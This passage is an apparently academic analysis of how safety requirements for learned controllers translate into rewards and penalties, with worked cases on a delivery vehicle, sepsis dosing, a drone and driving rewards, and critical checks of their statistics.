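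A second assumption is that the expert makes no mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert whose action comes from an unwanted source with probability η at each of T steps, and a learner that has to perform as well as the expert would without those mistakes. If the learner has only recordings, the number of runs it needs grows as (1 − η)⁻ᵀ. With mistakes on 1 per cent of 1,000 steps, that factor is about 23,000. If the learner can ask the same expert about states it reaches itself, the number grows only as a power of T.

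### Continuous actions

Foster, Block and Misra's method requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly in most runs. That is feasible when the choices are "stop" and "go", but a learned steering angle nearly always differs slightly from the expert's.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, prove how quickly such small errors can grow. Suppose the robot is a distance e from where the expert would be. It reacts to the wrong position, so its action may be off by e plus a learning error ε. If errors in position and action both carry over in full, the next position is off by up to

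e + (e + ε) = 2e + ε

The error can double at every step. After ten steps it can reach about 1,000 times ε.

Stability is not enough to prevent this, even though the effect of a push on a stable system dies away quickly, as it does for a ball at the bottom of a bowl. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, and the expert's actions vary smoothly. A learner can get a small average error on the expert's states, yet when its policy runs for T steps, the error is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times that average, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200 steps.

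The proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's data, so the learner has no information about which one it is controlling. An action that steadies one destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not copy the expert. In a simulation of these systems, doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data without trying out actions, even if the data include rewards.

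The theorem covers policies that are smooth, use only the current state and, if they add random noise, add the same kind in every state. It also assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state, because otherwise it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Sufficiently varied expert data can also prevent the exponential growth, because the data then show how the expert corrects deviations. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself may be unstable, there are problems on which every method that learns only from the expert's recordings fails.

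Lazzati and colleagues tested policies outside this class on 90 simulated robot-arm tasks. Policies that used the latest observation at every step succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Policies that predicted several actions from one observation and carried them out in sequence reached 89 per cent, and policies that acted on an observation from several steps earlier reached 94 per cent. Older observations contain less accumulated error, though they also helped the policies copy pauses in the human demonstrations. On several tasks, policies had about the same error on recorded actions but very different success rates. For a robot among pedestrians, acting on old observations would delay its reaction to someone who steps in front of it.

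### Feedback in perception

A robot's controller also affects what the robot perceives. If the robot brakes late, its camera gets a closer view of the pedestrian. The controller therefore changes the operational profile, and a miss rate measured with one controller may not hold with another. Similarly, *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports that the type of policy that looked most robust to errors in a robot's position readings in open-loop tests was the most fragile in closed loop. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing the whole system as well as the learned component, because analysing the component alone can miss risks from its interaction with the rest of the system.

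The difference between perception and control is therefore partly one of degree, and it also depends on how much the component controls. Imrie and colleagues contrast a learned controller that only steers a car with one that does all the driving, whose requirements overlap more with those of the whole car.

Engineers can still measure the perception system's miss rate again by labeling pictures from the new controller's drives. They can't label the controller's actions in the same way, because whether an action is safe depends on what the controller does next. For example, driving on for another half second is safe only if the robot then brakes.

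### Probabilities over whole runs

Controllers do have probabilistic requirements. The robot's limit of 0.4 struck pedestrians per million crossings is one, and Imrie and colleagues require their vehicle to reach its destination with a probability of at least 0.6. These probabilities refer to something different from an error threshold:

- For perception: P(N(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, where x is an input from the operational profile.
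- For control: P(τ contains a collision) ≤ δ, where τ is a trajectory produced by running the policy π.

In the second line, the policy determines which trajectories occur, so engineers have to run it to estimate the probability. Once training has produced a policy, they can do this by counting collisions over many crossings. They do not need to label any crossing with an expert's action, and the estimate ranks controllers A and B correctly.

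Such a test shows whether a policy is acceptable but gives little guidance on how to improve it. A policy with 0.4 collisions per million crossings collides on average once in 2.5 million crossings, and every other crossing produces the same result. When a collision occurs, the test does not show which of the 1,000 actions to change. The robot may have braked too late at step 900, or it may have been wrong to leave the kerb at step 400.

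Training needs a way to compare individual actions. Bagnell describes a method that replaces the expert's action with an estimate of the cost-to-go, the total future cost if the robot takes a given action and the expert then takes over. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) estimates it by trying an action at a random point in a run and observing the cost of the rest of the run. A harmless departure from the expert's action then gets a lower cost than a fatal one, even if both differ from that action by the same amount. But someone must first decide which outcomes count as costs and how to weigh them against each other, including outcomes as different as hitting a pedestrian and delivering a parcel late.

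## From hazard analysis to a reward function: a delivery vehicle worked through

Imrie and colleagues made these decisions for a simulated delivery vehicle and published its safety requirements, reward and test results together. Their method, AMLAS-RL, adapts the AMLAS guidance to reinforcement learning. Engineers who follow it build a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

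In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) sketched an early argument of this kind. It rests on showing that the system is in a safe configuration, can change its behaviour safely, or can switch safely to a fail-safe state. They warned that overly protective rewards and costs could remove the benefit of using reinforcement learning, while overly liberal ones could greatly increase the risk. They did not explain how to find a middle ground.

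AMLAS-RL makes that choice part of a process with six stages:

1. **Scoping:** derive the component's safety requirements from the hazard analysis.
2. **Requirements:** translate them into a form that engineers can train and test for.
3. **Data:** plan the training, the internal tests and the independent verification.
4. **Learning:** write the reward, then train and test the policy.
5. **Verification:** have a separate team test the policy, using a plan that the developers have not seen.
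6. **Deployment:** test the whole system with the policy installed.

### Three requirements

The vehicle carries cargo to a goal across an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all in random positions. An unsafe zone represents anything that could gradually harm the cargo, such as radiation. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step, whatever it does.

In the scoping stage, Imrie and colleagues set three requirements. The limit on time in unsafe zones came from a HAZOP. Collisions matter because people have to retrieve a damaged vehicle, which puts them at risk. The vehicle has to:

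- reach the goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6
- spend no more than 20 time steps per mission in unsafe zones
- keep the probability of hitting the obstacle to 0.1 or less.

The limit on unsafe zones has no probability attached, so a single mission with 21 unsafe steps violates it.

At the second stage, Imrie and colleagues decided that these requirements needed no translation because the policy controls the whole vehicle, but they warned the engineers that avoiding collisions and unsafe zones would conflict with reaching the goal.

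### The reward

The translation happened at the fourth stage, when the developers wrote the reward. With the signs they evidently intended, the reward at each step is

R = β(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) − 0.1 (if in an unsafe zone) − 10 (if it hits the obstacle)

where Dₜ is the distance to the goal at step t and β sets how much progress is worth. None of the three limits appears in this formula. The 0.1 is the price of one step in an unsafe zone and has nothing to do with the limit on collision probability.

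Without discounting, the progress rewards over a mission add up to β × (starting distance − final distance), because the distances in between cancel out. A vehicle that stops a few centimetres short of the goal earns almost the full amount, but its mission fails. The formula has no bonus for arriving and no penalty for using energy. Training episodes could also last 500 steps, to encourage exploration, although the energy lasts only 250. A vehicle that arrived at step 400 would therefore earn its full progress reward in training, but in use it would run out of energy before arriving.

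Every step in an unsafe zone carries the same penalty. The total penalty is 4 points for two missions with 20 unsafe steps each, and also for one mission with 10 and another with 30, although only the second pair violates the requirement.

The reward also penalises one collision as much as 100 unsafe steps, and Imrie and colleagues give no calculation for this ratio. In their internal tests, the vehicle averaged 15.94 unsafe steps and hit the obstacle in 7.56 per cent of missions. The average penalty per mission was therefore about 1.59 points for unsafe zones and 0.76 for collisions. A policy that never hit the obstacle but averaged 23.5 unsafe steps would incur the same total penalty, although it would break the limit on unsafe zones.

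A penalty that starts at the 21st unsafe step would match the requirement more closely, but this policy lacks the inputs to respond to it properly. It receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. It does not receive its remaining energy or the number of unsafe steps so far, so having used 19 of its 20 permitted unsafe steps cannot lead it to choose a longer route. The engineers would have to add the count to its inputs.

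Leaving the limits out of the reward is not necessarily a mistake, because engineers can train a policy with any reward, test it against the requirements, and adjust the reward if the policy fails. AMLAS-RL lets them return to an earlier stage to do this. But the tests then have to check exactly what the requirements demand.

### The test results

The developers ran 1,000 missions with random positions. The verification team ran another 500, plus 250 targeted missions in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used model checking, which calculates probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour. This model was based on 5,000 further trials.

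| Measure | Internal test | General verification | Start near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Internal trials ended only when the vehicle arrived, collided or ran out of energy, so about 32 per cent must have ended with no energy left. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 units of energy left, so they took about 89 steps. The vehicles that ran out of energy had 250 steps, so many of them probably got stuck rather than driving slowly. The reward does not penalise standing still outside an unsafe zone.

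Imrie and colleagues took the internal results as a sign that the policy met its requirements. The success rate doesn't establish this. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.602 ± 1.96 × √(0.602 × 0.398 / 1,000) ≈ 0.602 ± 0.030

or 57.2 to 63.2 per cent. A policy with a true success rate of 59 per cent would score at least 60 per cent in roughly a quarter of such tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 60 per cent, the vehicle would have needed about 626 successes in 1,000 missions. At an observed rate of 60.2 per cent, the test would have to include about 160,000 missions, whereas at 65 per cent about 250 would be enough. Training a policy that beats the minimum comfortably is therefore much cheaper than proving that a borderline policy meets it.

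The evidence on collisions is better. The interval around 7.56 per cent runs from about 5.9 to 9.2 per cent, all of it below the limit of 10 per cent. (The figure itself must contain a small error or come from a different number of trials, since 7.56 per cent of 1,000 missions is 75.6 collisions.)

The tests compare the average number of steps in unsafe zones with a limit of 20 that applies to each mission. If 80 per cent of missions had 5 unsafe steps and the rest had 60, the average would be 16, close to the reported 15.94, but 20 per cent of missions would have three times the limit. An average of 15.94 guarantees only that at least 24 per cent of missions stayed within the limit, because the average would be higher if more than 76 per cent had 21 or more unsafe steps. The model-checking property has the same weakness, as it calculates an expected number of unsafe steps and sets no limit.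 The developers could have counted the missions with more than 20 unsafe steps, since their training plan already recorded the time in unsafe zones for each episode.

But an average above 20 proves that some missions broke the limit, so the average of 23.48 steps in the targeted tests is clear evidence of a violation. The 57.6 per cent success rate in the same tests is weaker evidence that the vehicle fell short of the 60 per cent minimum, because with 250 missions the confidence interval runs from about 51 to 64 per cent. The judgement also depends on whether that minimum applies to missions on average or to every starting position, which the requirement doesn't specify.

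Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle failed both requirements when it started near the obstacle, and advised returning to the third stage. They did not deploy the vehicle, so they only described what the deployment stage would involve. Engineers would test complete missions with cargo and record the sequence of actions before each failure. They might add a shield, which replaces a dangerous action with one known to be safe. They would also look for unwanted behaviour that the reward permits, such as always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous for some cargo.

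### Two probable slips in the formulas

The printed reward is R = r − c, where c is −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. Because c is negative, subtracting it would increase the vehicle's reward by 10 for hitting the obstacle. The text describes c as a penalty, and the trained vehicle collided in only a small share of missions, so the sign was probably correct in the software.

The model-checking properties appear to have two labels swapped. In the definition of the vehicle's status, 2 means a collision and 3 means arrival at the goal. As written, the properties therefore require a collision (status 2) with a probability of at least 0.6 and arrival (status 3) with a probability of at most 0.1. The reported results, 60.4 per cent arrivals and 5.8 per cent collisions, fit the properties with the labels exchanged.

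Neither slip seems to have affected the results, but an engineer who copied the formulas could train a vehicle to seek collisions and then verify that it seeks them.

### Sudden dose changes in sepsis treatment

A hazard can also depend on two actions in a row. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, examined a policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The reward was 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −15 if not, plus smaller amounts along the way for changes in organ function and blood lactate.

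Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers analysed the treatment process using a variant of HAZOP. One hazard they found was a sudden change in vasopressor dose. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. They listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a doctor accepting bad advice from the policy. Five were in the policy's design and training, including missing input features, a coarse reward and an unsuitable training loss.

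They then measured how often the hazard occurred in the records of 2,160 patients. The policy recommended at least one jump between no vasopressor and the highest dose level for 35 per cent of patients, whereas the clinicians had made such a jump for 3 per cent.

Jia and colleagues did not change the reward to correct this. They gave the policy the latest change in dose as an extra input, and they added a term to the loss that training minimises:

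λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Here V is the difference between the recommended dose and the previous one, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike the vehicle's reward, this formula contains the safety threshold, and the policy can observe the quantity it needs to control.

The share of patients with a sudden jump fell to 8 per cent. Jia and colleagues considered their requirement met, but the requirement was only that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice", and 8 per cent is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. They also report only the combined effect of the two changes. The extra input may account for much of the drop, because the loss term as printed would do little to guide ordinary training. The recommended dose moves between five fixed levels, so a very small adjustment to the network usually leaves the term unchanged.

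The improvement came with a lower estimated return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same redesign, estimated the average return at 10.9 for the original policy, 8.07 for the modified one and 7.16 for the clinicians. The redesign therefore removed about three quarters of the policy's estimated advantage over the clinicians. These estimates come from a model fitted to past records, and neither policy was used to treat patients.

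In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues did change the reward of a similar policy, the AI Clinician. They used clinical opinion and the literature to define four hazardous decisions, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. They subtracted 30 points from the reward for each one and retrained the policy. They found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was large enough to change the policy's behaviour.

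Clinicians had made one of the four decisions 21,489 times in 984,269 data points. The original policy recommended them 20,079 times, and the retrained policy 18,929 times, so the penalty removed less than 6 per cent of the original policy's hazardous recommendations. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, but Festor and colleagues point out that the estimate uses the reward function. Part of the fall may reflect the new penalties, so we can't tell from it whether the treatment became worse, or by how much.

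A rule based on a fixed cut-off for high blood pressure may also have penalised some of the doctor's correct decisions. There is no agreed cut-off, and some patients, such as those with certain brain injuries, need a higher pressure than usual.

### Unsafe control actions of a drone

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) look for unsafe control actions by asking what happens if a controller omits an action, performs it when it should not, performs it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to the development of systems that learn, so that analysts also look for hazards that originate in the data and training.

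The drone policy that Senczyszyn and colleagues trained has no separate command for avoiding an obstacle. They therefore divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing phases, and treated avoidance as if it were a single action. They identified four ways this action could be unsafe: the drone doesn't avoid an obstacle, swerves when there is none, reacts too late, or turns with too little force.

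They then tested the avoidance phase with 20 flights in each condition. The drone passed a single tree on every flight in still air, 95 per cent of flights in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. Most failures happened because the drone turned too little or too much. They concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resembled those in training. Twenty flights are too few to support this, since one failure in 20 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent.

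The success rate also left out a safety requirement. Senczyszyn and colleagues write that even in still air, where every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. To score this phase, they used the penalty

−5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25

where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. It is zero at the required distance and reaches −5 on contact. Beyond 0.25 metres the formula would give a bonus, so it presumably applies only when the drone is too close.

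The analysis led to two changes in training. The drone practised for 3 million steps at each wind level, and the reward included a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides from the previous year (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), reports that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent. The slides give no separation distances after retraining, so it remains unknown whether the new penalty made the drone stay farther from obstacles.

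## Penalties: the price a reward puts on a violation

Imrie and colleagues penalized their delivery vehicle 10 points for each collision, and Festor and colleagues penalized a dosing policy 30 points for each hazardous decision. Neither group calculated its penalty from how often the event is allowed to happen. If a trained policy breaks its limit, a larger penalty may not correct it, because the size of a penalty does not determine how often the policy will incur it, and sometimes no penalty produces the level of risk that the requirement allows.

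### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which earns 10 points of task reward on average with a 2 per cent risk of a crash, or a long route, which earns 8 points with a risk of 0.1 per cent. The safety requirement limits the risk to 1 per cent. If each crash costs C points, the expected returns are

short route: 10 − 0.02C

long route: 8 − 0.001C

The two routes are equally good when 0.019C = 2, which gives a penalty of C ≈ 105. With a smaller penalty, the optimal policy takes the short route and runs twice the permitted risk, and with a larger one it takes the long route and runs a tenth of the permitted risk. At the switching point, both routes are optimal, and so is any mixture of them. Taking the short route on 47 per cent of trips meets the 1 per cent limit exactly, but no penalty makes that risk the only optimum.

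The penalty sets how much task reward the controller will give up to reduce the crash risk. At C = 50, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth half a point of task reward, however high or low the risk already is. The limit of 1 per cent does not appear in the calculation, so the resulting risk depends on the rewards and risks of the available routes. If roadworks cut the long route's reward to 5 points, the switching point rises to about 263. A controller retrained with the same penalty of 200 then takes the short route instead of the long one, and the risk rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent.

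Adding a third route does not necessarily help. Suppose it has a risk of exactly 1 per cent and earns 8.9 points. It meets the requirement and earns more than the long route. But with the penalty included, it beats the short route only if C is above 110 and the long route only if C is below 100, so it is never optimal. To be optimal at some penalty, it would have to earn more than about 8.95 points, the value at 1 per cent risk on a straight line between the other two routes.

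Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that, in machine learning generally, a fixed weight can reach only the trade-offs on the convex envelope of the curve. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit less than 1. If the weight on sin x is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. If the weight is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which keeps sin x further below the limit than necessary and gives the worst possible value of cos x.

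Even when a suitable weight exists, engineers have to search for it. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to work without at least half of its parameters. Finding a weight that came within one percentage point of that target took seven full training runs. For a controller, each run would also need enough test missions to measure its crash risk. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty can relax a requirement as much as openly raising a limit from 1 to 2 per cent, but looks like routine tuning. They do not object to penalties for preferences, such as a smooth ride.

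### Reading the price from a reward

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised a way to work out how much risk a reward tolerates. They compare the returns for a car that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway there, and one that stays parked. Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, so the parked car should have a higher return than the one that crashes.

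If it does, there is a success probability p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This is called the indifference point. A policy that succeeds less often than p has a lower expected return than not driving, so 1 − p is the highest crash risk at which driving still pays. For every crash at that point, the car completes p/(1 − p) full trips and half of another, which gives

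distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 in detail, mostly with help from their authors. In one of the 10, the car could not crash. Of the other nine rewards, seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway to the destination than for staying parked.

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point for each metre of progress and reportedly deducted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A car that crashed halfway through a one-kilometre trip therefore earned about 501 points, while a parked car earned zero. Another reward deducted points for driving below a target speed, so a car that stayed parked until time ran out lost about 3,700 points, while one that crashed halfway gained 175.

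One of the two rewards that passed came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing road junctions. The car lost 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for getting across. With 4 seconds for a successful crossing and a time limit of 20 seconds, the returns are

- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

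so p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835. Crossing the junction pays as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5 per cent of its attempts. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, this is one crash every 0.11 kilometres. For the other reward, which also charged more for faster collisions, the figure was 1.02 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with the crash rates of human drivers. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Under the most cautious reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver would still score higher on average by driving than by not driving.

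The comparison is rough. The human figures cover police-reported crashes on all kinds of road, while simulators count every collision, and several of the tasks consisted entirely of junctions or roundabouts. One of the rewards was for a racing game, which they say should not be judged by real-world standards. They also had to assume speeds and trip lengths for some papers. But a factor of 2,000 leaves room for a lot of error, and no plausible change in these assumptions would justify a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked.

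A car trained with one of these rewards may still avoid most crashes, because a crash forfeits the progress it would have earned on the rest of the trip. This deterrent is lost when the car can avoid a crash only by giving up that progress. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an obstacle that blocks the road. If the car receives a small penalty for each step it waits, the total eventually exceeds the collision penalty, and driving into the obstacle yields a higher reward than waiting.

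### How the penalties came about

Knox and colleagues also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which gives extra reward for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or overtaking. They examined eight of the 13 in detail, and none distinguished the shaping rewards from what the designers actually wanted. A car collects shaping rewards at many steps but is penalised for a crash only once, so shaping can reduce the relative weight of the crash penalty without anyone intending it.

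All eight research groups that described their design process used trial and error. They trained a policy, looked at how it drove and changed the reward weights until they were satisfied. A penalty chosen this way reflects what worked for one algorithm in one simulator, and nobody has compared it with an acceptable crash rate. Only one of the 10 papers published its full reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode.

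No later audit seems to have repeated these counts. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed several of the same papers along with some newer ones, and found that most added up terms for safety, progress and comfort. They considered fixed collision penalties hard to interpret because a penalty's effect depends on the size of the other terms. They also objected that a fixed penalty punishes a light bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The only method they found for validating a driving reward was the set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues.

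Language models now do some of the trial and error in designing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward, trains a policy with it and revises the reward. In later rounds, the model mainly adjusts the weights on the reward terms being summed.

### The same test on newer rewards

The indifference test is easy to apply to rewards published since. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a car 25 points for a successful trip and takes away 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car gets zero, p is 15/40, or 0.375, from these numbers alone. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked even if the car hits a pedestrian on just under 62.5 per cent of its trips. Additional rewards for speed and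 progress raise that figure. The calculation covers only the reward, and other parts of a system may keep the risk down.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives a car 1 point for reaching a goal. For a collision, it subtracts a weight between 0 and 3, drawn at random during training, plus a tenth of the car's speed. With the highest weight and a speed of 10, the car loses 4 points. Ignoring the smaller reward terms, the break-even success rate p is 4/5, so driving has a positive expected reward if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in five.

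*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or leaves the road by more than half a metre, the whole stretch scores −5, regardless of how far the car got. Progress within that stretch therefore cannot offset the penalty, although progress in earlier stretches still can.

Many designers add penalties for events that come before a crash. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for a short time to collision and for pedestrians inside a safety buffer, and a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car also receives this bonus, which makes driving less attractive by comparison and moves the indifference point towards safety.

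### From a tolerated crash rate to a penalty

Engineers can also run the test backwards. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip is worth 10 points, a parked car gets zero and the operator tolerates one crash per 500,000 kilometres. The distance formula gives

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × 10 = 500,000

so there are 49,999.5 successful trips per crash, which earn 499,995 points between them. The crashed trip has to cancel this out. It earned 5 points before the crash, so the penalty must be 500,000, which is 50,000 times the value of a trip.

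A penalty C chosen this way limits the risk of a crash. Staying parked returns zero, so the optimal policy must return at least zero. If a trip can earn at most R, then R minus C times the crash probability cannot be negative, so the crash probability cannot exceed R/C. For the two-route robot, a penalty of 1,000 guarantees a risk of at most 1 per cent. The actual risk is again 0.1 per cent, because the robot takes the long route. The guarantee applies only to an optimal policy in the training environment, and only if staying parked is possible and safe.

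Below the ceiling, the reward still trades safety for progress. With a penalty of 500,000, a manoeuvre that gains one point per trip raises the expected reward if it adds less than one crash in 500,000 trips.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would at least give the terms a common unit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a 10-kilometre trip were worth 10 dollars, driving would break even at one death per 11.6 million kilometres. Breaking even does not show that this rate is acceptable, and a hazard analysis may well set a stricter limit.

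### What very large penalties do to learning

A penalty of 500,000 that occurs once in 50,000 trips is hard to learn from. It gives the return of a single trip a standard deviation of about 2,200 points. Engineers would need about five million trips to estimate a policy's average return to within a standard error of one point, which is a tenth of the value of a trip. Training algorithms use far fewer trips per update, and most of their batches would contain no crash. The network that estimates returns would also have to cover a range from 10 to −500,000, and an error of 0.01 per cent of that range equals the value of five trips.

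*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) measured how the size of a penalty affects safety and learning speed. In a small grid world, the learner had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and a random move replaced a quarter of its actions. The learner lost 0.1 points with each step, and the lava penalty ranged from 0 to 5. When the penalty was too small, the learned policies ended up in the lava, which ended these losses. When it was large, the policies were safer but took longer to learn.

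Knox and colleagues discuss a more basic objection, that the penalty for collisions has to be mild if the car is to learn anything. At the start of training, nearly every trip ends in a crash, so with a harsh penalty, staying parked soon has the best return. A parked car then gathers no experience that could help it learn to drive better.

They reply that refusing to move is the right choice for a car whose current policy is not safe enough to drive. A penalty low enough to get a beginner moving is also too low once the car drives well. They propose keeping the real penalty in the definition of the task and helping the learner in other ways. Engineers could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They could also begin with a small penalty and raise it to its real value during training, so that the final policy is optimal for the reward they want.

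Knox and colleagues did not test this and list a demonstration as future work. Results from Nangue Tasse and colleagues offer some support. They trained a simulated robot to reach goals among hazards, with a penalty that started at zero and grew with the range of returns the algorithm had estimated. The robot collided far less often than one trained by the same algorithm with a fixed penalty of 1, and it still learned to reach the goals, though it earned less reward. These penalties were far less than 50,000 times the value of the task.

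### When a finite penalty is enough

The two-route robot runs some risk whichever route it takes. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies a case better suited to penalties, in which every action has a deterministic outcome and failure must never happen.

Their analysis starts from the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. One of their examples is a robot driving on a shelf. It can stop anywhere on the shelf, so those states are in the kernel. Once it has gone over the edge, it has not failed yet, but no action can keep it from breaking when it reaches the floor. The reward is deliberately perverse, because the robot loses points while it drives along the shelf and gains points while it falls. Without a penalty, driving off is the best choice from some positions.

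Suppose there is a longest time T for which a controller can delay failure after leaving the kernel. The theorem then states that there is a finite threshold p\*, and that for every penalty above it, each optimal policy

- avoids failure from every state in the kernel, and
- earns as much as any policy that never fails could earn.

Increasing the penalty further changes nothing, because a policy that never fails never pays it. For a process with discrete steps, a sufficient threshold is

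p\* = (B + D − V) / γᵀ

B is an upper bound on the discounted reward the controller can collect between leaving the kernel and failing. D is the largest difference in immediate reward between an unsafe action and a safe one, divided by γ. V is the lowest return that a safe policy has to accept from any state in the kernel. The numerator is therefore an upper bound on what the controller could gain by giving up safety. Dividing by γᵀ offsets the discounting of a penalty that arrives T steps later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a threshold from the same kind of comparison, also for actions with deterministic outcomes.

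Reward shaping can raise the threshold a penalty must reach to prevent violations. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay between the ground and the edge of radio range. With a reward only for reaching the target state, any penalty above zero was enough. They then gave it one point for each step near the target height, regardless of its speed. The threshold rose to 111 because the satellite could now collect points while moving too fast to avoid a violation.

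Engineers can rarely calculate the smallest sufficient penalty. They would need to know the kernel, the longest delay before failure and the worst return of a safe policy. Finding that return means solving the safe control problem the penalty was supposed to solve. A very large penalty is harmless in theory but brings back the learning problems. Massiani and colleagues also leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. Their proof treats the values of safe and doomed states as independent, but adjusting a network for one state usually changes its output for others.

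Many popular algorithms also add a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, so that the policy keeps trying different actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty can then rule out violations entirely, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. But once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as in the strictly constrained problem. Engineers can therefore train with the bonus and deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action. In experiments, these policies also kept further away from hazards, because states with few safe actions allow less randomness.

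### When outcomes are random

On a real street, even a perfect controller can't reduce the risk to zero. Massiani, Heim and colleagues expect their result to carry over if the controller can still avoid failure under every possible disturbance. The two-route robot can do this only by staying at the depot. Once the penalty C exceeds 8,000, the expected return of the long route, 8 − 0.001C, is negative, and the optimal policy never leaves. This matches the theorem, because staying has the highest expected return of any policy that never crashes.

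If no policy has zero risk, every policy's expected return includes some penalty, and each increase in the penalty can make the policy sacrifice more task performance for a smaller reduction in risk. If the requirement permits some risk, the problem from the two-route example recurs. Massiani and colleagues construct a case with one safe and one risky action, where exactly one penalty makes the permitted risk optimal. At that penalty the two actions have equal value, so every other level of risk is also optimal, including failing every time. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to requirements that allow a non-zero risk.

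Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the aim. They looked for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of failure, whatever the task rewards are, and arrived at

penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D / K

In this formula, D is the longest expected episode length under any policy that eventually ends the episode. K measures how much the robot's choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending, and the smaller K is, the larger the penalty has to be. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and D is 100 steps, the penalty is 200 at K = 1 and 2,000 at K = 0.1.

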